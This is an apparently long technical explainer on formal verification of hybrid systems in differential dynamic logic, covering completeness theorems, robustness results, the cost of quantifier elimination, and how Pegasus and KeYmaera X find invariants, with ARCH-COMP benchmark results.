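The discrete theorem then follows from the continuous one. A valid dL formula can be proved from formulas of FOD, and each of those can be proved from its discrete translation. Platzer chose this route because a direct proof would have had to handle loops, nested modalities and differential equations all at once.

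### What the theorems say about invariants

Every safe system has the loop invariants its proof needs, and dL can express them. So even if an attempt to prove a valid claim fails, suitable formulas exist and dL has the rules needed to combine the parts.

Some safe loops have no invariant in real arithmetic, the kind that Platzer wrote down for the car and the bouncing ball, so the theorems do not guarantee one. If every safe loop had such an invariant, a computer could decide whether any loop that contains only assignments, tests and choices is safe. It would run two searches at once. One would try every formula of real arithmetic as a loop invariant, which quantifier elimination can check for such loops. The other would unroll the loop further and further in search of a violation. One search would always succeed. But these loops can simulate any Turing machine, so the computer could also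 decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

A safe loop of this kind still has an invariant in FOD. The previous section's check for invariants of differential equations does not help with it, because that check requires a formula of real arithmetic, possibly with a few extra functions such as sine and exponentials.

### Hybrid systems are no harder than their parts

*Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) explains why one might have expected hybrid systems to be harder than either discrete programs or differential equations. Discrete programs are undecidable because they can simulate Turing machines, differential equations are undecidable because they can define the whole numbers, and hybrid systems have both problems.

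The theorems show that a computer with an oracle for differential equations can answer every question about hybrid systems, and so can a computer with an oracle for discrete programs. Platzer sums this up as "hybrid = continuous = discrete", which concerns what is provable in principle. The proofs give upper limits on how much a formula grows when we translate it but, as he notes, no lower limits, so they don't show how much of the growth is unavoidable. Formulas can certainly grow, since translating into the discrete fragment may first turn a claim about programs into one about differential equations and then turn it back.

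The correspondence also suggests where to look for proof methods. Induction is the main method for loops, so differential equations must have a form of induction too. Differential invariants are one such form, and Platzer notes that he introduced them before proving the discrete theorem. The theorem also shows that numerical schemes such as Euler's method can contribute to exact proofs despite their errors.

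### Deciding with an oracle

The theorems also give a procedure that uses an oracle to decide whether a dL sentence is true. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so its truth does not depend on the state. The procedure can also decide whether a formula with free variables is valid. Putting "for all" in front of the formula for each free variable produces a sentence that is true exactly when the original formula is valid.

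A sentence is either true in every state or false in every state. Therefore either the sentence or its negation is valid, and by the continuous theorem the valid one has a proof from formulas of FOD. A computer can list all possible proofs and use the oracle to check whether the FOD formulas in them are valid, until it finds a proof of the sentence or its negation. The same procedure works with an oracle for the discrete fragment.

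No computer can serve as the oracle, because this procedure would then decide all of dL, including the whole-number arithmetic inside it, which is undecidable.

The two theorems also cannot replace each other's oracles. Their proofs are constructive, so a program can carry out both translations, but applying them in turn doesn't settle the original claim. A claim about a hybrid system becomes one about differential equations, then one about discrete programs, then one about differential equations again, and the formula gets longer. Platzer calls this a "cycle of mutual reductions" and explains that only an independent method for handling one of the fragments can break it. That method need not be complete, since dL carries over to hybrid systems whatever it can prove about differential equations or discrete programs.

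### Where the oracle is unnecessary

Two results from 2026 dispense with the oracle for claims that are robust, meaning that sufficiently small disturbances do not affect their truth.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, enforce robustness by restricting how formulas are written. A formula's claims must use strict inequalities such as `x > 0`, and its assumptions must use weak ones such as `x ≥ 0`. This rules out claims like `−x² ≥ x²`, which is true only at x = 0. A program that has to reach its goal may test whether two measured quantities differ by less than 0.1, but not whether they are exactly equal, which a real sensor could not establish.

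For diamond formulas of this kind, dL is complete without an oracle, even if loops repeat any number of times. This holds because an open set contains rational numbers, so a proof can name a concrete value wherever the formula requires one to exist, and a compactness argument limits how long the run has to be. The result covers proofs that a machine can reach a goal, or that a faulty controller can reach a crash. It does not cover the safety of a control loop, which is a box formula.

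Platzer and Qian's *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) covers box formulas for a single polynomial differential equation, over a limited time and with bounded sets of starting states and safe states. An earlier article of theirs, which Symbolaris lists under 2025, covered such formulas for closed sets of starting states and open sets of safe states. Under those conditions, there must be some distance between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Loop invariants usually don't meet this requirement, because the same formula J describes both the states before a pass through the loop and the states that count as safe after it.

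The example is a cart that has to stay between −2 and 2. At x ≥ 1 the controller sets the velocity to −1, at x ≤ −1 it sets it to 1, and in between it may choose any velocity from −1 to 1. It acts at least once every half second. The loop invariant is `−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ −2 ≤ v ≤ 2`. A cart at x = −2 with velocity 1 satisfies the invariant but is at zero distance from the unsafe states.

Platzer and Qian therefore relax the requirement only at the first instant. Every starting state must satisfy the safety condition, and the motion must be in the interior of the safe set at every later moment, even if it starts on the edge of the set of starting states. The cart at −2 meets this condition because it moves inwards immediately. If a claim meets the condition, an algorithm finds a proof of it in dL. So once someone supplies a loop invariant whose Step condition is robust in this sense, an algorithm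 can complete the proof without further ideas or an oracle.

They also explain that robustness would be hard to drop, because a complete calculus for exact claims over a limited time would make the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem decidable. This is the problem of determining whether a solution of a linear differential equation reaches zero within a given time.

Useful invariants are not always robust. For example, if the braking car starts to brake at the last possible moment, with `v² = 2b(m − x)`, it stays exactly on the edge of its invariant until it stops at m. Platzer and Qian's algorithm is not guaranteed to succeed on this claim, although the dI rule proves it in one line.

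## Are invariants the only difficulty?

In their article on Pegasus, Sogokon and colleagues describe finding invariants as one of the greatest practical challenges in verification and, in theory, the only challenge in proving hybrid systems safe. Platzer is more guarded in his 2019 overview. He writes that in theory, the proof of a valid safety formula can fail only if the invariants it needs are not formulas of real arithmetic, but in practice it can also fail because the computations take too long.

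The argument behind the claim has four steps:

1. Axioms replace assignments, tests, choices and sequences with smaller programs. They are equivalences, so no true claim becomes false along the way.
2. Every safe loop has an invariant that dL can express. This follows from the continuous completeness theorem, which guarantees a formula of FOD.
3. If someone supplies formulas of real arithmetic as invariants for the loops and the differential equations, a computer can decide whether each one is correct. This follows from the work of Liu and colleagues and of Platzer and Tan on polynomial differential equations.
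4. What remains is real arithmetic, which Tarski's quantifier elimination decides.

The completeness theorem guarantees an invariant in FOD, but the computer's check needs one in real arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't show that invariants are the only difficulty. Finding an invariant of a safe loop is easy in one sense, because `[α*]P` is always one, but using it only restates the claim that the loop is safe. "Finding an invariant" therefore has to mean finding one that a computer can check.

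The claim is correct on that reading. Given suitable real-arithmetic invariants for every loop and every differential equation, the proof needs no further ideas. But some safe systems have no such invariants, and the remaining arithmetic can take impractically long.

### A safe system with no invariant in real arithmetic

The previous section showed that some safe loops have no real-arithmetic invariant, but the argument used Turing machines and gave no example. A theorem by Almagor, Kelmendi and colleagues (2020), in *Invariants for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, leads to a small one without any loop:

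```
x′ = −y,  y′ = x,  u′ = −2v,  v′ = u
start:      x = 1,   y = 0,  u = 1,  v = 0
bad state:  x = −1,  y = 0,  u = 1,  v = 0
```

The point (x, y) moves around the unit circle, with x = cos t. The point (u, v) moves around an ellipse, with u = cos(√2·t). In the bad state, x = −1 and u = 1. The first holds only when t is an odd multiple of π, and the second only when √2·t is an even multiple of π. If both held at once, √2 would be a ratio of two whole numbers. It is irrational, so the system never reaches the bad state.

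Yet no formula of real arithmetic can serve as the invariant. The pairs of positions on the circle and the ellipse form a torus, the surface of a ring. Because √2 is irrational, the motion comes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus. An invariant I that includes the start and excludes the bad state must include the whole motion, so states in I lie arbitrarily close to every point. It must also exclude every state from which the motion later reaches the bad state, and those states lie arbitrarily close to every point too. But a formula of real arithmetic divides the torus into finitely many regions, curves and points, so at least one whole region would have to lie entirely inside I or entirely outside it. This is impossible because every region contains both states that I must include and states that it must exclude.

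Almagor and colleagues prove this in general for linear differential equations with a single starting state. A theory is o-minimal if each definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals, and their result covers every o-minimal theory that extends real arithmetic. Real arithmetic with the exponential function is such a theory, so adding exponentials would not help in the example.

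But engineers would not call this system safe, because it comes arbitrarily close to the bad state, and an arbitrarily small change to the starting values can lead it there. For some systems, this kind of fragility is the only obstacle to having an invariant. *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of the Real Numbers* (2024) deals with loops that multiply the state by a fixed matrix on each pass. If such a loop starts in a bounded set and would still be safe from a slightly larger one, it has a real-arithmetic invariant.

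### Existence gives no method

If real-arithmetic invariants exist, a computer can in principle find them by listing all formulas and checking each in turn. If none exist, the search runs forever without revealing that none exist. The invariant from the completeness theorem does not help, because proving that it holds at the start requires the oracle, which no computer can replace.

Even for one linear differential equation with one starting state, it can be hard to tell whether a real-arithmetic invariant exists. Almagor and colleagues take any sum of exponentials

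`f(t) = a₁·e^(b₁t) + … + aₙ·e^(bₙt)`

where the coefficients are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and construct a system that has a real-arithmetic invariant exactly if f has no zero up to a given time. In 2020 nobody knew an algorithm for deciding this. A computer can find a zero where f changes sign, but f may also touch zero and turn back, and a numerical method cannot distinguish that from a very near miss.

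There is an algorithm for the corresponding question about loops that repeat a matrix multiplication. If such a loop is safe, it visits only finitely many states before it enters the region that a general construction covers, so the algorithm can add those states to the invariant one by one. A continuous motion traces out a curve before it enters that region, and the curve may not be definable in real arithmetic.

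*O-Minimal Invariants for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2018) explains that, in general, these loops have no smallest o-minimal invariant, so a search cannot compute the tightest invariant once and then compare it with the unsafe states. Every linear differential equation does have a strongest invariant made only of equations, and algorithms can compute it, but equations cannot express a condition such as `x ≤ m`.

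### What the arithmetic costs

Quantifier elimination always ends, but it may take far too long. The usual method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space of variable values into cells where no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell decides the formula.

For the polynomial x² + y² − 1, the method first finds the values of x where the number of points at which a vertical line meets the circle changes, −1 and 1. These two points and the three intervals they separate make five pieces of the x-axis. Over the middle interval, the circle divides the vertical direction into five parts: below the circle, the lower arc, the inside, the upper arc and above the circle. Over each of the two points there are three parts, and over each outer interval only one, so the plane has 13 cells.

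To find the values −1 and 1, the method computes new polynomials that no longer contain y. With more variables it repeats this elimination, and each round can roughly square both the number of polynomials and their degrees, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4, about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. This is the worst case, and many formulas are much easier, but adding one parameter to a model can make a proof that took seconds infeasible.

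KeYmaera X sends its arithmetic to Mathematica or to Z3, a general-purpose solver. The older KeYmaera could also use virtual substitution, a method that works when the variable to be eliminated has a power of at most three. Platzer calls more scalable nonlinear arithmetic an important future challenge.

As an earlier section mentioned, KeYmaera X can also check certificates instead of trusting the solver. The Goal condition for the car shows what one looks like. We have to show that `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)` and `b > 0` imply `x ≤ m`. Suppose instead that x > m. Then consider this sum:

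```
2b(x − m)            positive, since b > 0 and x > m
2b(m − x) − v²       not negative, by the invariant
v²                   not negative, as a square
```

The three lines add up to zero, which is impossible for one positive number and two nonnegative ones. The checker only has to multiply out the sum. Such a certificate exists for every valid formula that has only "for all" quantifiers, but according to Platzer, finding one is practical only for problems of medium complexity.

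Users can often make the arithmetic easier by splitting it. The acceleration case in the car's proof involves seven variables: x, m, v, A, b, ε and the duration s. It requires that

`v² + (A + b)(As² + 2sv)  ≤  2b(m − x)`

follows from the controller's test, which has ε in place of s. We can first prove the lemma `As² + 2sv ≤ Aε² + 2εv` from the assumptions that A and v are not negative and that s lies between 0 and ε. This involves only four variables. Then we give short names to the longer expressions, with c for A + b, w and W for the two sides of the lemma, q for v² and r for 2b(m − x). What remains is

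`c ≥ 0  ∧  w ≤ W  ∧  q + cW ≤ r   →   q + cw ≤ r`

which has five variables and almost no structure. No general rule tells a prover where to split a formula. In this example the lemma expresses the physical idea that the worst case is the longest reaction time, so it comes from the same kind of insight as an invariant.

The form of an invariant also affects how much computation a proof takes. Sogokon and colleagues explain that KeYmaera X allows only rational coefficients. Irrational roots would slow down the algebra, and rounded floating-point numbers would make exact answers harder to obtain.

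### Exponentials and sines

If an invariant contains sines or exponentials, so does the arithmetic at the end of the proof. Real arithmetic is undecidable with sine but may be decidable with exponentials. The exponential case was still an open question in 2020, but it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a general conjecture about transcendental numbers, is true.

*Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) allows a small error instead. It covers all functions defined by polynomial differential equations with rational initial values, including sine, cosine and the exponential, but requires every quantifier to range over a closed, bounded interval.

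Take the claim that eˣ < 3 for every x between 0 and 1. The polynomial `p(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6` differs from eˣ by less than 0.12 on this interval. The method replaces eˣ with a number w that is within 0.12 of p(x), and forms two statements of real arithmetic:

```
stronger:   for every x in [0, 1], every such w is below 3
weaker:     for every x in [0, 1], some such w is below 3
```

The stronger statement implies the claim, and the claim implies the weaker statement. The largest value of p on the interval is about 2.67, so w is always below 2.79. The stronger statement is true, which proves the claim. If the weaker statement had been false, the claim would have been false too.

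This tolerance is too coarse to decide whether eˣ < 2.75, because the stronger statement is false and the weaker one is true. Adding the next two terms, x⁴/24 and x⁵/120, reduces the error to less than 0.004. Then w is always below 2.73, so the stronger statement is true.

Platzer and Qian prove that this method always works for true claims that contain only strict inequalities, even if "for all" and "there exists" alternate. dL derives the accuracy of the polynomial from the differential equation `y′ = y`, which defines the exponential function, so each function does not need its own new axiom. The method also works for formulas with free variables. If a formula describes which controller settings are acceptable, the stronger version is a condition in ordinary real arithmetic, and one proof covers all settings that satisfy it.

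The method may fail on claims with no slack. For example, cos x ≤ 1 holds with equality at x = 0. If the polynomial also equals 1 there, the stronger statement requires 1 plus the tolerance to be at most 1, which is false for every positive tolerance. An exact invariant does prove the claim. By the dI rule, `sin² x + cos² x = 1` stays true, so cos x is never above 1.

### When safety survives small disturbances

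The torus, the touching zero and cos x ≤ 1 are all difficult because the claims have no margin. For some claims about motion that do have a margin, an algorithm can replace the oracle.

Platzer and Qian (2024), in *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems*, consider a polynomial differential equation over a limited time. The starting states form a closed and bounded set, and the safe states form a bounded set without its boundary. If every motion stays safe until the time limit, a computer can construct a dL proof of this as follows:

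1. A numerical solver computes a formula p(x₀, t) that approximates the state at time t of the motion that started at x₀.
2. dL proves, with differential invariants, that the true state is always within some distance η of this approximation.
3. Real arithmetic confirms that every state within η of p(x₀, t) is safe, for all starting states and all times up to the limit.

As in the argument for Euler's method, the motions keep a positive distance from the unsafe states, so it is enough to choose η smaller than half this distance and compute a more accurate approximation if necessary. The starting state and the parameters can stay symbolic, but only within a closed and bounded range.

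Loop invariants usually break the condition on the sets, so the 2026 article by Platzer and Qian relaxes it at the first instant. A motion may start on the edge of the safe set if it moves into the interior at once and stays there. Their example from the previous section is a cart that moves at a speed of at most 1 and has to stay between −2 and 2. The controller runs at least every half second and turns the cart back if it is at ±1 or beyond.

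In the Step condition the cart may begin at x = −2, where no approximation is accurate enough. Platzer and Qian therefore treat a short initial stretch separately. They prove that during this stretch the distance from the unsafe states grows at least as fast as some power of the elapsed time. For the cart, the distance after t seconds is at least t, so after a tenth of a second it is at least a tenth of a unit, and approximations are accurate enough from then on.

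Because of this result, they call dL "complete for robust loop invariants". Someone still has to supply the loop invariant, but if it meets the relaxed condition, an algorithm finds the rest of the proof. The loop may run forever, but each stretch of motion needs a time limit, like the cart's half second, and the sets involved have to be bounded. The car's safety formula covers every positive braking rate, so each of its parameters would need a bounded range before the result applied.

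Even the relaxed condition excludes some simple true claims. Suppose the cart's controller reverses at ±1.5 instead of ±1. A cart just short of 1.5 that moves right for half a second ends up just short of 2, so the invariant still works. But with no margin left, the theorem no longer applies, although solving the equation proves the claim immediately. With ±1.49 the theorem applies again. Platzer and Qian also give an algorithm that takes a tolerance from the user and always ends with a correct answer. It returns either that the claim is robustly safe or that some motion comes closer to the unsafe states than the tolerance allows. For the controller that reverses at ±1.5, it gives the second answer however small the tolerance.

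Robustness doesn't remove the need for loop invariants. Abou El Wafa and Platzer explain why their completeness theorem for robust systems has to exclude loops inside box formulas. The formula

`[x := 0; (x := x + 1)*] P`

means that P is true for every natural number x. With one such loop for each variable and `p² > 0` as P, the formula expresses that the polynomial equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm decides whether such equations have solutions. It follows that no set of rules proves all the true formulas of this kind, even though their only inequality is strict.

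### Computing all the trajectories instead

Reachability tools do not need anyone to supply an invariant. They start with a set of states, such as a box, and compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in the next short time step, then repeat this from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit. The computation is automatic and works for many nonlinear equations that have no known solution.

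Its weakness is that errors accumulate. Take the rotation `x′ = y, y′ = −x` and a small square of starting states. After an eighth of a turn the square stands on its corner, and an upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If a tool draws a new upright box around the result after every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after a full turn, although the true set of states is back where it started. Modern tools avoid most of this growth by using shapes that turn with the motion, but some usually remains for nonlinear equations. One application of the dI rule proves that a point never leaves its circle.

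*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off from the perspective of theorem proving. Tools that accept only simple dynamics, such as piecewise linear motion, scale well. Others handle nonlinear dynamics effectively over short periods but lose precision over longer ones. The paper gives the example of a predator–prey benchmark that covered only 3.64 time units in the 2025 ARCH-COMP, a competition for hybrid systems tools. Theorem provers can handle unlimited time and symbolic parameters, but usually need an expert to guide the proof.

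A reachability computation can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time as well. If the cart starts at 0, it stays between −0.5 and 0.5 during the first pass of the loop, between −1 and 1 during the second, and between −1.5 and 1.5 during the third. The range doesn't grow in the fourth pass, because the controller turns the cart around. The cart can therefore never leave this range, and the computation has found a loop invariant that nobody had to propose. This works only if the computed ranges stop growing before they include an unsafe state.

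The car is a harder case because it stops exactly at m if it starts to brake at the last possible moment, so an enclosure with any error in that direction extends beyond m. A numerical tool also needs values, or narrow ranges, for the braking rate, the acceleration and the reaction time, whereas the proof with the loop invariant covers all their values at once.

Platzer and Qian point out that trusting an enclosure means trusting both the mathematics of the approximation and the program that computes it, including its floating-point rounding. With their 2024 construction, a numerical tool can compute the approximation over a limited time, and dL can prove how accurate it is.

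## How are invariants found automatically, and how often does the search succeed?

A computer can check a proposed invariant, so it can also search for one by testing candidates until one works. For differential equations, the most direct version of this search fixes the form of the formula and leaves the coefficients undetermined.

### Templates

Suppose a point moves in the plane and we want an invariant `p ≤ 0`, where p is a polynomial of degree 2. Its most general form is the template

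`p = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + a₃x² + a₄xy + a₅y²`

with unknown coefficients. The formula must hold at the start, stay true during the motion and exclude all unsafe states. Together these conditions form one statement of real arithmetic: there are numbers a₀ to a₅ such that, for all x and y, all three are true. Quantifier elimination decides this statement. If the answer is no, the search moves on to a larger template, with a higher degree or with several polynomials joined by "and" and "or". Every formula of real arithmetic fits some template, so the search eventually finds an invariant if real arithmetic can express one.

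Sogokon and colleagues explain why this doesn't work in practice. Every unknown coefficient is another variable for quantifier elimination, which soon becomes too slow, and a polynomial has many coefficients:

| State variables | Coefficients at degree 2 | Coefficients at degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 |
| 16 | 153 | 4,845 |

For a system with six state variables, a single polynomial of degree 4 leads to a formula with 216 variables. An invariant that combines two such polynomials needs 426.

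The practical methods still use templates, but each replaces the general condition with a stricter one that a faster algorithm can solve, and so misses some invariants.

### First integrals

A first integral is a quantity that the motion never changes, like the energy of a pendulum without friction. A polynomial p is a first integral if its Lie derivative is the zero polynomial. For the rotation `x′ = y, y′ = −x`, the Lie derivative of the template above is

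`p′ = a₁y − a₂x − a₄x² + 2(a₃ − a₅)xy + a₄y²`

This is the zero polynomial only if every coefficient is zero, so a₁, a₂ and a₄ must be zero and a₃ must equal a₅. Apart from an added constant and a common factor, the only solution is `x² + y²`. These equations are linear, so linear algebra solves them quickly even with hundreds of unknowns.

The method also finds quantities that are hard to guess. Sogokon and colleagues apply it to Kasner's equations, a special case of Einstein's equations of gravity:

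`x′ = yz − x²,  y′ = zx − y²,  z′ = xy − z²`

The template of degree 2 has ten coefficients, and setting its Lie derivative to zero gives 16 linear equations. Solving them gives the first integral `xy + xz + yz`. Because the computation finds every solution, it also proves that every first integral of degree 2 is a multiple of this one plus a constant.

To turn a first integral into an invariant, we compute its smallest and largest values on the starting states. If a point rotating around the origin starts within 1/2 of (2, 0), its distance from the origin is between 1.5 and 2.5, so it always stays in the ring `2.25 ≤ x² + y² ≤ 6.25`.

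Several first integrals together can determine the path. The system `x′ = −y, y′ = x, z′ = xy` has the first integrals `x² + y²` and `x² + 2z`. (The Pegasus article prints `x² + z`, but its Lie derivative is −xy, not 0.) A motion from (0, 1, 0) therefore satisfies both `x² + y² = 1` and `x² + 2z = 0`, which together describe a single closed curve.

Many systems have no conserved quantities except constants, which can't separate safe states from unsafe ones. For `x′ = −x`, the only polynomials with Lie derivative zero are constants.

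### Darboux polynomials

A Darboux polynomial has to satisfy `p′ = g·p` for some cofactor g, so the search needs templates for both p and g. Take `x′ = x² − x` with the templates `p = x + a` and `g = bx + c`. The condition is

`x² − x  =  (bx + c)(x + a)  =  bx² + (ab + c)x + ac`

so b = 1, ab + c = −1 and ac = 0. There are two solutions, p = x with cofactor x − 1, and p = x − 1 with cofactor x. Both polynomials keep their sign, so a motion that starts between 0 and 1 stays there.

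The equations in this small example already contain the products ab and ac. Larger templates give a large nonlinear system, which takes far more computation to solve than the linear equations for first integrals. Pegasus therefore uses two algorithms that Yiu-Kwong Man published in 1993 for solving differential equations in closed form. For one system with right-hand sides of degree 4, the algorithms found three Darboux polynomials in under a second. But when Sogokon and colleagues wrote, nobody knew a general method for deciding whether a system has any Darboux polynomials, or how high their degree can be.

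Darboux polynomials can also combine into a first integral. In the system `x′ = x, y′ = −2y`, the polynomial x has cofactor 1 and y has cofactor −2. Since 2·1 + (−2) = 0, x²y never changes.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a polynomial p that is at most zero on all starting states, is positive on all unsafe states, and cannot rise above zero during the motion. The simplest way to ensure the last condition is to require `p′ ≤ 0`, and a more general way is to require `p′ ≤ λp` for some number λ.

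These conditions are inequalities, which are harder to solve than equations. The usual method replaces the condition that a polynomial is never negative with the stronger condition that it is a sum of squares. Semidefinite programming, an efficient numerical method for optimising over certain matrices, can then search for the squares and the coefficients of p at the same time.

As an example, consider the motion `x′ = −x + 3y, y′ = −y`. It starts in the disc `x² + y² ≤ 1`, and the states with `x ≥ 2` are unsafe. The disc itself is not an invariant, because at a point on its edge where x = y the distance from the origin is increasing. An ellipse works:

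`p = 2x² + 5y² − 6`

Three identities prove it:

```
Start:    −p   =  5(1 − x² − y²) + 3x² + 1
Unsafe:    p   =  8(x − 2) + 2(x − 2)² + 5y² + 2
Motion:   −p′  =  (2x − 3y)² + y²
```

In the first line, 1 − x² − y² is never negative in the starting disc, so −p is positive there. In the second, x − 2 is never negative in an unsafe state, so p is at least 2 there. The third line shows that p never increases. Once a computer has found the numbers, anyone can check these lines by multiplying them out.

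Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a sum-of-squares search will miss them. The search also has to fix λ in advance, since otherwise λ would multiply the unknown coefficients of p. Pegasus tries a range of values for λ and for the degrees of the polynomials. It can also search with linear programming, which is simpler but covers fewer cases.

### Certificates that only look right

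Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers, and a certificate can be wrong by an amount too small to see. For the motion above, take the polynomials `x² + by² − 3`, where b is still open. Then

`−p′  =  2x² − 6xy + 2by²`

which is a sum of squares exactly when b is at least 2.25. Suppose a solver returns 2.2499. On the line x = 1.5y, p now increases at the rate 0.0002·y². At y = 1 this would not show in any plot, but at y = 100 the rate is 2. The region `p ≤ 0` is not an invariant either, because the motion crosses its edge outwards near that line, very slowly.

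Sogokon and colleagues show the same effect in one of their test problems. A numerical solver found a region that contained all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and in the plot no motion seemed to leave it. Zooming out revealed states from which the motion does leave. Pegasus therefore rounds the coefficients of a numerical result to fractions and checks the conditions exactly with quantifier elimination before passing the result to KeYmaera X.

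### One condition behind several methods

The dI rule, Darboux polynomials and barrier certificates all limit how fast a quantity may approach zero. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, derive them from one condition. To keep `h ≥ 0` true, it is enough that

`h′ + η(h) ≥ 0`

where η is a function that is zero at zero, never decreases and is not too steep. To see why, compare h with a number z that starts at zero and follows `z′ = −η(z)`. Since η(0) = 0, z stays at zero. The condition prevents h from falling faster than z would from the same value, so h can't pass below zero.

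- If η is zero everywhere, the condition is `h′ ≥ 0`, which is the dI rule.
- If η(h) = kh for a positive number k, the condition is `h′ ≥ −kh`. This lets h shrink as long as it slows down near zero. Darboux polynomials fit here because, over a limited time, the cofactor stays above some number −k.
- If η is strictly increasing, h is a control barrier function, which engineers use widely to build safe controllers for robots.

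In the third case the motion also depends on an input u that a controller chooses, and every state needs at least one permitted input that satisfies the condition. Panja and Platzer's example is a car that follows another at a distance. Here the controller sets the car's speed u directly, the car in front drives at a constant speed w, and h is the gap between them minus the required minimum. The gap changes at the rate w − u, so with η(h) = λh the condition becomes

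`u ≤ w + λh`

If the car in front drives at 20 metres per second, λ is 0.5 and there are 10 metres to spare, the car behind may drive at up to 25 metres per second. With no metres to spare, the limit is 20 metres per second. Standing still always satisfies the condition, so a safe input always exists.

The condition must hold in each state, and the right input may change during the motion. Panja and Platzer's proof rule, as printed, concludes that one constant input is safe for the whole motion. That doesn't follow when the system needs different inputs at different times, so the rule needs a controller that can keep adjusting the input.

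Engineers often use control barrier functions without proving that the functions satisfy the condition. Panja and Platzer point out that existing checks that use semidefinite programming have the rounding problem described above. If η is a polynomial, they reduce the question to real arithmetic instead. They have not yet implemented their rules in KeYmaera X.

### Discrete abstraction

The methods so far look for a single polynomial, but many invariants combine conditions on several polynomials with "and" and "or". Discrete abstraction starts with a list of polynomials and divides the state space into cells according to whether each polynomial is negative, zero or positive. Two polynomials give up to nine cells. For each pair of neighbouring cells, the computer uses the invariant check from an earlier section to decide whether the motion can pass directly from one to the other. Together,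 the cells that the motion can reach from the starting states form an invariant.

This method will find a real-arithmetic invariant if one exists and the list contains the polynomials in its formula. The remaining problem is to choose the list. Adding every plausible polynomial is not an option, because each one can triple the number of cells, and ten can give 59,049 cells.

Pegasus takes candidate invariants from the safety claim, from the factors of the right-hand sides of the differential equations, and from quantities with a physical meaning. For a linear system, it can find better candidates using the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes the motion. These show the directions along which states grow or shrink, and they supply straight boundaries that the motion cannot cross. If every motion of a linear system approaches the origin, the system also has elliptical invariants, which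 a computer can find by solving a set of linear equations.

For a single equation `x′ = f(x)`, the method is complete. The motion stops wherever f is zero, so it cannot pass such a point. Adding the endpoints of the starting set to the list gives the exact set of reachable states.

### How Pegasus combines the methods

No single method works for most problems, so Pegasus runs them in sequence, starting with the fast ones. The usual order is first integrals, then Darboux polynomials, then barrier certificates. Whenever a method finds an invariant, Pegasus adds it to the domain constraint, so the next method only has to handle the states that remain. The search ends when the domain constraint implies safety or when time runs out. This strategy, called differential saturation, automates the differential cuts from the section on motion.

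Sogokon and colleagues illustrate this with a motion in the plane:

1. The variable x is a Darboux polynomial and starts positive, so `x > 0` stays true.
2. With `x > 0` in the domain constraint, the analysis of signs shows that `y > 0` stays true as well. Without the first step, it would not have been an invariant.
3. Within the remaining quarter of the plane, the search finds a barrier certificate of degree 2 that excludes the unsafe states.

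The resulting region has sharp corners, which the region `p ≤ 0` of a single polynomial barrier certificate could not reproduce.

In a variant of the problem, the starting states lie on both sides of the line x = 0, and Pegasus instead uses the Darboux polynomial to split the problem. No motion crosses that line, so the states with x negative, zero and positive form three separate problems. The first two contain no unsafe states, and a barrier certificate solves the third.

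Pegasus can also separate a large system into parts. In `x′ = x, y′ = x + y`, the equation for x does not contain y, so Pegasus looks for invariants of x first and uses them when it searches for invariants involving y.

### How often Pegasus succeeds

Sogokon and colleagues tested Pegasus on 150 safety problems that involve differential equations but no loops. Of these, 71 have two variables, 30 have three, and 35 have between 4 and 16. The other 14 are random combinations of two smaller systems and test whether a method can handle unrelated parts at once.

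The combined strategy solved at least 100 of the 150 problems, since the article reports its total running time for the 100 it solved fastest. It solved 16 problems that none of the four methods solved alone, and 7 of these were combined systems, where each part may need a different method. Finding an invariant almost always took longer than checking it, especially for barrier certificates. First integrals were the quickest to check. Invariants from the analysis of signs were quick to find but took the longest to check, because their formulas are often long.

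Without its heuristics, Pegasus failed on several problems that it solved with them, but it also solved two that no other configuration could. Such trade-offs are unavoidable under a time limit, because time that one method spends without success is not available to the others.

The problems come from published papers, many of which introduced a method for finding invariants and used examples chosen to suit it. Where a paper gave only the differential equations, Sogokon and colleagues added the starting states and safe states. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how Pegasus would perform on equations from a new engineering project, and the researchers say a larger collection of problems is urgently needed.

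### The ARCH-COMP results

The theorem-proving category of the ARCH-COMP competition gives more recent numbers and also covers systems with loops. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe three ways of running each problem. In the automatic mode, KeYmaera X receives only the model and the claim. In the second mode it also receives hints such as loop invariants, and in the third a user has written out the main steps of the proof as a script. These are its results for the first and third modes in 2026:

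| Problems | Number | Proved automatically | Proved with a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small examples of typical designs | 61 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 85 | 101 |
| Games against an adversary | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 5 | 8 |

KeYmaera X had 300 seconds for each case study and 60 seconds for every other problem.

The automatic mode proved 59 of the 141 nonlinear problems (42 percent) in 2025 and 85 (60 percent) in 2026. Part of the gain may come from the setup. The 2025 tests, reported in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025), ran on a different computer and used only one program for the arithmetic, while the 2026 tests could use either of two for each problem. The problems have also been the same since 2020, so developers have had years to adjust their tools to them.

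The mode with hints fell from 96 proofs to 56, fewer than the automatic mode found without hints. Mitsch and colleagues attribute the drop to an interface change that stopped KeYmaera X from falling back on its automatic search when a hint failed. The 56 therefore doesn't measure how useful hints are.

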